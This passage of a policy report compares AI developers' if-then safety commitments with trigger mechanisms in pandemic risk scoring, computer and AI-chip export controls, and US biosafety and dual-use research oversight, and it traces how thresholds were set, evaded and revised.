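It also covers only viruses that someone has found. The 2009 H1N1 virus came from pigs, and no one had identified it before it infected people, so no one could have scored it beforehand. An AI developer doesn't have this problem with its own models, since it has each one before anyone else can use it.

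No one owns a wild bird flu virus or can hold it back the way a developer can hold back a model, so a high risk score can only lead others to prepare. In RAND's terms, the score is a signpost without a trigger. Public health officials therefore had little reason to invent an if-then commitment for wild viruses, though laboratories that work with dangerous viruses come under separate controls.

A virus also changes after it is assessed. The CDC scored an H7N9 strain from 2013 and then had to assess the 2017 strain separately, because the virus had evolved and the stockpiled vaccine no longer matched it well. Anthropic's tests every three months were meant to deal with a similar problem in finished models.

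## Export controls: performance limits on computers and chips

The United States has restricted computer exports since the early Cold War, because powerful computers help with designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines. It usually sets a performance limit, and sellers need a government license to send machines above that limit to countries such as China. The limit is an input metric, so it applies even if nobody has shown that a particular machine would be dangerous in the buyer's hands.

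### Why the limit is a number

A seller or a customs officer can look up a computer's specifications, but neither can easily find out what the buyer will do with it. In 1996 the United States set separate limits for civilian and military buyers in a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a license, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Sellers had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military. In China that could be very hard, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), because sometimes only the US government had the information.

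After the change, some computers reached China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American officials could visit a computer after delivery to confirm where it was, but a visit didn't show how the owner used it, and China had not allowed such visits. In August 2000 the government went back to a single limit for both kinds of buyer.

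The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), it explains that a computer's performance rating must be easy to work out, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. A seller can usually calculate it from published specifications without running the machine.

### A thousandfold rise

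The modern limits grew out of a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, which at first covered about ten named machines. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measure, called composite theoretical performance, combines the speeds of a computer's processors for different kinds of arithmetic. It estimates the hardware's maximum speed, which is usually higher than its speed on real problems.

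The limit then moved repeatedly. The table leaves out several steps in between.

| Year | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | "Supercomputers", with precautions that varied by country |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | China, Russia and similar countries |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | The same group, all buyers |
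| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same group |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | The same group |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops | The same group |

Presidents changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Manufacturers pressed for most of these changes because a fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office computers.

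### Finding room for a threshold

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study meant to give the limit a stronger basis. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) began with three premises. There must be important military tasks that need a powerful computer, and countries of concern able to carry them out, or there is no reason for a limit. The computers must also have features that make them possible to control, or the limit cannot be enforced.

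They used these premises to find the range in which a limit could work:

- The lower bound is the most powerful computer that a country of concern can get anyway. It may build the machine itself, or buy a model so common and so widely resold that no one can track it.
- The upper bound is the least powerful computer that can do the first important military task above that level.

To find the upper bound, they asked the people who did the military work to name the smallest computer that could usefully do it, and then looked up its rating. The answer often depended on how soon the work had to be finished. A computer that takes a month to break a code is of little use if the message matters for only a day.

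In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for an enforceable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would have been enforceable and would have kept both groups out of reach. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so an enforceable limit would no longer keep the first group out of reach after about two years, or the second by the end of the decade.

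This is much like the "sell-by date" that Haasnoot and colleagues later estimated for water policies. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months. They explained that the whole system would fail if computers anyone could buy were powerful enough for every important task, because any limit low enough to block a task would then be unenforceable. New tasks that needed still more computing power could make an enforceable limit useful again.

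The government's limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers matched the study's first group of tasks, but its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was well below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the military limit. The second premise was largely an assumption, because GAO also found that the study had no empirical evidence for its lower bound and that neither the study nor the government had assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers.

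*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, judged that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become difficult to find a very important task that a country of concern would probably pursue and that a shortage of controllable computers would seriously hold back.

### Clusters and a new formula

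By 2000 buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" as a measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors.

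GAO also criticized how the president justified each increase. A 1997 law required a report to Congress on every potential military use of the newly decontrolled computers, but the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known uses. In January 2002 the administration raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000, predicting that ten companies would be selling machines of about that power by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them.

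Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department told GAO that clusters had made the controls ineffective, but a 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not replace a single powerful machine. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said clusters were easy to build but laborious to run.

In 2006 the United States adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on it the year before. The formula is:

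adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of all other processors

Speed here means trillions of additions and multiplications per second on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision format that scientific simulations use. Vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, were found in specialized supercomputers. They got three times the weight of other processors because they came closer to their theoretical speed on real problems.

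The Bureau's guide gives the example of a Cray supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary processors, each capable of 5.2 billion operations per second. Its rating is 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024, or about 1.6 weighted teraflops, more than twice the 2006 limit. If a buyer connected the same number of similar processors with standard network cables, in servers of four processors each, the rating would be 0.006 weighted teraflops, because only one server counts, however many are connected. The government couldn't control such clusters, so the rule focused on machines with special connections.

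In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau explained that the 0.75 limit took account of clusters that Chinese institutions were already running, which is the reasoning behind the lower bound. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the agencies could not document how they had arrived at 0.75. The change also ended the license requirement for 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licenses with extensive conditions since 2002.

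The Wassenaar countries kept raising the limit. The last increase, from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, came in the Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), because commercial database servers were getting close to 29. The Bureau expected no change in the number of license applications, so the increase mainly kept the limit in line with the market.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

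The 2006 formula left out arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, because counting it made cheap processors look more powerful than they were for scientific work. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has a rating of zero. AI developers later came to rely on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the formula missed most of what made a chip useful to them. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, does about 9.7 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits.

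In October 2022 the Bureau issued a rule aimed at such chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip sold to China needed a license if it met two conditions:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

For the A100 the first figure is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The result is the same at 8 bits, where the chip does 624 trillion operations per second. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

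Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which had the same processing speed but needed no license because its connections were limited to 400 gigabytes per second. The company later slowed the connections on its next chip, the H100, which ran at 900 gigabytes per second, and sold that version in China as the H800. Slower connections hinder the training of large models, since thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, but engineers can partly work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

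The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023 with a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It dropped the condition on connections and named the first figure total processing performance. It also added performance density, total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Group | Which chips | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Performance of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | License needed, and the Bureau would normally refuse it |
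| Lower | Performance of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller had to notify the Bureau first, and the Bureau could then require a license |

These limits applied to data-center chips, and gaming chips faced lighter rules. The density test was meant to keep buyers from getting the same computing power from several smaller chips. Three chips with a performance of 1,600 each add up to 4,800, but if each measures 200 square millimeters, its density is 8, which puts it in the upper group. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses too, because slower connections no longer exempted a chip.

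### More redesigns, and a new policy for China

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just under the lower group's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 has much less processing power than the H100 but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI in China, she would control it the next day.

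The government did not act on the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the chip needed a license because of its memory and connection speeds. By July it had changed its policy and promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 percent going to the government.

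In January 2026 the Bureau turned that decision into a rule, which kept the 2023 limits but changed how it treats chips above them. For chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, the Bureau would now review applications to sell to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 gigabytes per second, qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. Sellers have to show that exports won't cause shortages in the United States, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the amount sold to American customers.

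Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese chips. This version of the lower-bound argument is only partly convincing. Huawei's best chip in 2025 had a total processing performance of about 12,000, so chips well above the 2023 limit were already available in China. But Huawei could make far fewer of them than Nvidia, and the H200 was more powerful. Goodman and colleagues treated a computer as uncontrollable only if it was both powerful enough and easy to get in quantity. By that standard, Huawei's chips could justify raising the limit somewhat, but not to 21,000.

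### The judgment behind the number

Export controls require less proof than an AI commitment does. A chip needs a license because of its specifications, and no one has to test whether it would help anyone build a weapon. The license requirement is also legally binding, and the government, not the manufacturer, decides whether the sale goes ahead. The government can relax its response a great deal without changing the threshold, as it did in the January 2026 rule.

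Still, the limits reflect a view about dangerous capabilities. Goodman and colleagues wanted to base them on the least computing power that specific military tasks required. Karnofsky similarly starts from a harmful act and asks what would make it possible. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau justified its chip limits partly by what AI models trained on the chips could do, such as improving the design of weapons. In 2025 it briefly extended the controls to the weights of some advanced models.

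Export officials judge a whole class of machines in advance and then apply that judgment mechanically, whereas an AI developer has to assess each model. Officials could work this way because a given simulation needs roughly the same computing power whoever runs it, though better software slowly reduces the amount. A chip's performance is a much weaker guide to the abilities of a model trained on it, because those also depend on the developer's data, methods and number of chips.

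Export controls and AI commitments also differ in how they treat competitors. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, another company's dangerous model did not justify Anthropic releasing its own. Governments have to relax an export limit once buyers can get the same thing elsewhere, because sellers then lose business without the limit protecting anyone.

Engineers can also design a chip to fall just below a limit, because they set its speed before they make it. Nvidia did this when it chose a figure of 2,368 for the H20. AI developers can't yet aim just below a capability threshold as precisely, because they learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Training compute is easier to plan, so a developer could stop just short of a limit on it.

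## Biology: biosafety levels and review of dual-use research

Two sets of rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms resemble if-then commitments in AI. Biosafety levels set the precautions for handling an organism, and Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels loosely on them. Dual-use review, which Anthropic did not name as a model, covers legitimate research whose results someone could misuse. It is closer to a capability trigger than biosafety levels are, because it applies before an experiment begins.

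### How a laboratory gets its level

The American biosafety levels come from a manual first published in 1984 by the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Each of the four levels adds to the precautions of the one below.

| Level | Suitable for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms not known to make healthy adults ill | Standard practice on an open bench |
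| BSL-2 | Organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Specially trained staff, restricted access during work, and enclosed cabinets for anything that could splash or get into the air |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled | Specially engineered laboratories and closer supervision |
| BSL-4 | Exotic organisms that often kill, with a high risk of infection through the air | The strictest isolation, with a supervisor controlling access |

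NIH also sorts organisms into four risk groups. Group 1 organisms don't make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment. The biosafety level depends on the work being done with an organism, so it doesn't always match the risk group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the CDC advised that laboratories could test patients' samples at BSL-2 but should grow the virus only at BSL-3.

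The scientist assesses the organism and then the planned procedures, and chooses a biosafety level. Others review that choice before the work starts (Tradeline, *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities*, 2022). The institution makes the final decision in consultation with the lead scientist (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, 2024). Institutions with NIH funding for genetic engineering must also have a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. Some experiments need NIH's approval as well as the committee's before they begin, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists several.

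The manual has no legal force. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes it as "an advisory document", although some agencies require grant recipients to follow it. The system's legal penalties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess listed dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2023, the program had 226 registered organizations and 8,599 registered people.

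### What Anthropic's levels kept

Anthropic kept the graded levels and the matching of safeguards to danger, but in 2023 it had no record for AI models comparable to the one behind biosafety precautions, which developed from records of laboratory workers who fell ill. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike counted 3,921 such infections, fewer than one in five of which had followed a known accident. That suggested many workers had breathed in the organism without noticing, which is one reason the higher levels focus on preventing airborne exposure.

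The record of laboratory incidents in biology is far from complete, though. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), no single repository collects incident reports, and many never leave the institution where the incident happened. As a result, nobody can say with confidence how often an organism escapes from a BSL-3 laboratory.

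A laboratory also usually knows which organism it has and can look up what that organism does, so the biosafety manual has no counterpart to Anthropic's schedule of tests.

Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, while separate rules, such as the Select Agent Program, deal with theft. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels cover both, and the higher levels mostly guard against theft and malicious users.

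When an organism is related to a BSL-4 organism and its risk of transmission is unknown, the manual requires BSL-4, the strictest level, until the laboratory learns more. Anthropic similarly activated stronger protections in May 2025 without proof that its model was dangerous. The laboratory has a firmer basis for caution, because its organism is related to one known to be deadly.

### From Asilomar to the Fink report

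In the 1970s, when scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, they began reviewing experiments in advance. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if its containment matched the estimated risk, but that some experiments should wait for better facilities.

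NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment, and made them a condition of its grants. Researchers had proposed the principles for their own field, and NIH adopted them before anyone had fallen ill from the new technique. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear.

Asilomar was about accidents, but deliberate misuse became a bigger concern after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Earlier that year, Australian researchers had reported that they had unintentionally made mousepox lethal even to vaccinated mice. Other scientists argued that the researchers could have predicted this result.

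The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, convened a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), recommended that experts review seven types of experiment before they took place. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
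- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless organism harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn an organism or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted existing biosafety committees to do the first review and proposed a national advisory board to guide them. The government set up the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not make the reviews compulsory. For the next eight years, experiments on the Fink list triggered no required response.

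### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. They had produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. About 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus did not spread easily between people.

The advisory board saw the papers only when the work was finished. In December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out key details. The researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, and the journals published both papers in full. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his paper to the journal, much as the United States requires licenses to export restricted chips.

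Supporters of this research argue that it shows which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, which helps officials decide what vaccines to prepare. They add that only such experiments can prove that a wild virus could start a pandemic. Critics fear that an accident or theft could start a pandemic, and they think safer methods, such as work on weakened viruses, would provide most of the benefit. Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the risks against the benefits with so little data on accidents. Others reply that many fields assess risks with incomplete data.

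### The 2012 trigger, step by step

The US government published its first policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012, the same week as the board's reversal. A companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions their own duties. Together they made the Fink committee's idea into a working trigger:

1. The lead scientist checks whether a project uses any of 15 listed organisms and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu.
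2. If it does, reviewers at the institution ask whether the project produces, aims to produce, or "can be reasonably anticipated to produce" any of seven effects.
3. If so, they ask whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture or national security.
4. If the answer is yes again, the institution and the funding agency agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which may change the experiment, the precautions or how the scientists share the results.

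The seven effects mostly follow the Fink list. The government dropped weaponization as a separate item and added two others: making a population more susceptible to an organism and recreating an extinct organism.

The first step is a mechanical check of whether an organism is on the list. The second is a forecast by experts, and the third is a judgment about what other people might do with the knowledge. The list keeps the number of reviews manageable, but it leaves out any organism that nobody thought to include. Neither the SARS virus nor the related MERS virus was on it. In 2017 a Canadian team said it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with funding from a drug company. The American policy did not apply, because the work was in Canada, the funding was private and horsepox was not one of the 15 on the list.

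Of the regimes outside AI, biology's is the closest to a capability trigger. Reviewers ask whether researchers are about to create something with a dangerous property, and protections must be in place before it exists. In a nuclear plant or an epidemic, officials mostly respond to something that has already gone wrong. The Federal Reserve's stress test also comes before any harm, but it checks for weakness in a bank rather than danger to others.

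Dual-use reviewers, however, have to predict what an experiment will produce before there is an organism to test, whereas an AI developer can test a model during or after training. This gives biologists more lead time but weaker evidence. The prediction can be so hard that, in the mousepox case, experts disagreed even afterward about whether the result had been foreseeable.

### A pause and a new framework

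In 2014, CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That October, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. Such work is called gain-of-function research, although scientists also use that term for many harmless experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered.

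The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. "Enhanced" meant that researchers had made it more transmissible or more harmful. The framework did not list specific organisms. If an agency in the department, usually NIH, wanted to fund a project that it reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it had to refer the project to a department-wide group of experts for advice before deciding whether to fund it.

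By early 2023 the group had reviewed three projects. Defenders of the system concluded that little research of this kind existed and that oversight was adequate. Critics suspected that NIH was referring too few projects. The public record doesn't show which view is right, because the department did not publish its assessments or the number of projects that researchers withdrew after a referral. No other federal agency adopted a comparable process.

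GAO found in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which left agencies free to interpret it differently. The government's biosecurity board also reviewed the rules that year, and both reviews called for clearer language, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. In testimony to the House, the board's chair, Gerald Parker, asked Congress to have experts study options for an independent oversight body (Parker 2023).

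### A trigger with a number

One disputed project shows how much depended on definitions and what a more mechanical rule could achieve. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, used NIH money for research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Some critics say the 2014 pause should have covered it. Others say it did not, because the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced that ability. NIH concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

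In 2016, NIH attached a condition in terms that EcoHealth had proposed. If any modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH immediately. This condition, set seven years before Anthropic's policy, was very nearly an if-then commitment, with a measured property, a numerical threshold and a fixed response.

The condition relied on the grant recipient to report itself. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that should have stopped the work. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. In January 2025 the health department barred the organization from federal funding for five years. The numerical threshold was clear, but NIH and EcoHealth still disagreed about whether the researchers had followed the rule, and NIH had not caught the problem at the time.

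### Two categories that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic policies into one:

- Category 1 extended dual-use review to every organism and toxin regulated by the Select Agent Program and some others, with nine types of experimental outcome in place of seven.
- Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It applied whatever organism the researchers started from, which would have made a case like EcoHealth's harder to exclude. The funding department had to review these projects as well as the institution and the funding agency.

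The new policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The definition did not require near-certainty, but it excluded outcomes that were possible yet highly unlikely. It gave no numerical threshold.

The policy still did not cover research that received no federal money. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that private organizations carried out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

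Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### From review to prohibition

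The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and those with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. It defined the term as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, and listed outcomes similar to those in the earlier policies. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. Some scientists welcomed stricter rules, but several experts called the wording vague and too broad, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution* reports.

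The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The new policy replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its seven outcomes are almost the same as those of 2012, but the list of organisms is gone, and so is the emphasis on pandemics. The greatest change is in the response:

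| Policy | Organisms covered | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed organisms and toxins | Any of seven effects, with results someone could misuse | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced one | Department-wide review before funding |
| 2024 (never in effect) | A longer list, plus any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Nine outcomes for the list; enhancement for the others | Review, with an extra level for pandemic pathogens |
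| 2026 | Any harmful organism or biological toxin | Any of seven outcomes that could have significant negative consequences for society | No federal funding; independent review if the outcome is only possible |

Research falls under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that could "potentially" do so may receive funding only after an independent body has checked that it is not in the banned group. No numerical threshold separates a substantial risk from a potential one. Officials should also weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its dangers, which gives them more room for judgment.

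Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either group. An official at the institution must certify the application under penalty of law. The independent body should give its advice within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared safe. Someone who hides dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. These checks address one weakness of the 2017 framework, under which a project that NIH did not refer never reached the reviewers. The funding agency still makes the final decision, which a bill before Congress in 2025 would have given to an independent board.

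The trigger can also apply after work begins. Scientists must keep reassessing their projects, and if one may have crossed into the banned group, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This requirement is similar to EcoHealth's condition but has no tenfold figure.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even when scientists use software to design new organisms, but the policy applies once they propose to make one. The White House will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where biology and AI overlap.

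### Objections and replies

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the new policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy's broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that investing in safer facilities and training would be better than a ban.

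Supporters reply that the dangerous experiments are a tiny part of research on infectious diseases, so banning them will not cripple the field. *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, written by the advocacy group Biosafety Now after the 2025 order, makes this case. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit government-wide prohibition of such work.

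The supporters' argument holds only if officials read the definitions narrowly, and the record so far is mixed. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects as possibly dangerous. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to a Chinese-language news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some of the others were antibody studies not directly connected to a pathogen. Officials suspended these projects even though the 2025 order, much like the 2026 policy, covered only work that could have significant consequences for society. They may apply the new wording more narrowly, but the suspensions show what a broad definition can include without a list of organisms to limit it.

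### Late 2026

The policy gave agencies until mid-November to send guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the independent reviewers are in place. NIH confirmed this in a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the suspensions were still in force in September. The funding ban doesn't apply to research that has no federal money. But institutions that receive federal funds for any life sciences research must check all their life sciences research against the definitions. Every year, they must also report to their main federal funder any work in either group that others pay for. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to set up equivalent checks, and a group of agencies is to consider new laws or regulations for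 privately funded research.

NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. In August, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards and removing requirements for low-risk work. Under the draft, institutions would have to report any suspected laboratory infection and any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including a potential exposure (NIH, 2026). Public comments closed on October 19.

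## Why most triggers respond to hazards already present

In three of the five fields, the main trigger responds to something that has already gone wrong. The other two, export controls and dual-use review, act on a property of a chip or an experiment before anyone has used it to cause harm, as AI commitments try to do with models. The table lists the main trigger from each field.

| Regime | What is watched | Threshold | Who measures | Who decides | Response | Lead time |
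|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency levels | **Observed:** plant readings and events | Preset values, or a count of lost barriers | Plant operators | Shift manager | Staff mobilize; officials may move the public | As little as 30 minutes in a 1975 study |
| Bank capital rules | **Observed:** capital ratios | Leverage under 4%, for example | The bank, each quarter | Nobody; the number decides | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, then closure | Two quarters or less for nearly half of the failed banks |
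| International health emergencies | **Observed:** cases and their spread | An extraordinary event that endangers other countries | Health ministries | WHO's director-general | Non-binding advice | Weeks at best, for countries not yet affected |
| Chip export controls | **Anticipated:** computing performance | Total processing performance of 4,800, for example | The manufacturer | Bureau of Industry and Security | License needed, and often refused | Until buyers can get the same elsewhere |
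| Dual-use review (2026) | **Anticipated:** likely result of an experiment | "Substantial risk" of a listed outcome | The lead scientist | The funding agency | No federal money | The time before the work starts |
| AI commitments | **Anticipated:** tested capabilities | A capability that each company words for itself | Mostly the developer | The developer | Stronger safeguards; in some frameworks, a halt | Unknown; depends on the buffer |

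### Reasons to wait for damage

Existing damage is easier to measure than the risk of future damage, and officials can check a threshold against past cases. Bank regulators had hundreds of failures to learn from. But those records would also have supported an earlier trigger, since GAO found that bad loans gave one to two years' warning and that capital is a lagging indicator. A long record helps calibrate forecasts as much as damage measurements, and both are harder to calibrate without one. Few reactors have melted down, so NEI had to rely on calculated chains of failure when it ranked some of its triggers.

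Officials also have to defend costly orders. The Swiss court that ruled against FINMA accepted that Credit Suisse was short of cash, but not that the contractual condition for the write-off had been met. Evidence of damage is the safest defense in such a dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, however, refuses chip sales without any evidence about what the buyer would do. It can do this because sellers must ask for permission first. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found a similar arrangement in nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, where governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that their products stay within it.

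Another reason is the fear of false alarms. Everyone can see an unnecessary evacuation or a warehouse of unused vaccine, but it is hard to prove that officials prevented a disaster. The criticism of WHO in 2010 is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because WHO's 2009 trigger was the observed spread of the virus, which had reached 74 countries. Waiting for the hazard to appear did not protect WHO from the accusation of overreacting, and in 2021 a different panel criticized the slow response to COVID-19.

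The history of the rules explains more of this pattern. Behrens and Özcan observe that several high-risk industries adopted risk thresholds surprisingly late, often after an accident that harmed the public. The United States first set safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. The nuclear emergency classes, the bank capital rules and the current health regulations also followed disasters. People who write rules after an accident know which measurement would have given warning, and they build a trigger around it. This history doesn't explain every case. Bank stress tests also followed a crisis, but they estimate losses under hypothetical future conditions, and the scientists at Asilomar wrote their rules before anyone had fallen ill.

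The clearest difference among the cases is whether someone has to ask permission before acting. An exporter applies for a license and a scientist applies for a grant, so an official can refuse because of a forecast, and the export or research waits for the decision. Epidemics and bank runs start without an application, so there is nothing for an official to refuse. Releasing an AI model is more like exporting a chip, because the developer can hold it back, but the 2023 commitments gave no official the power to approve or refuse a release.

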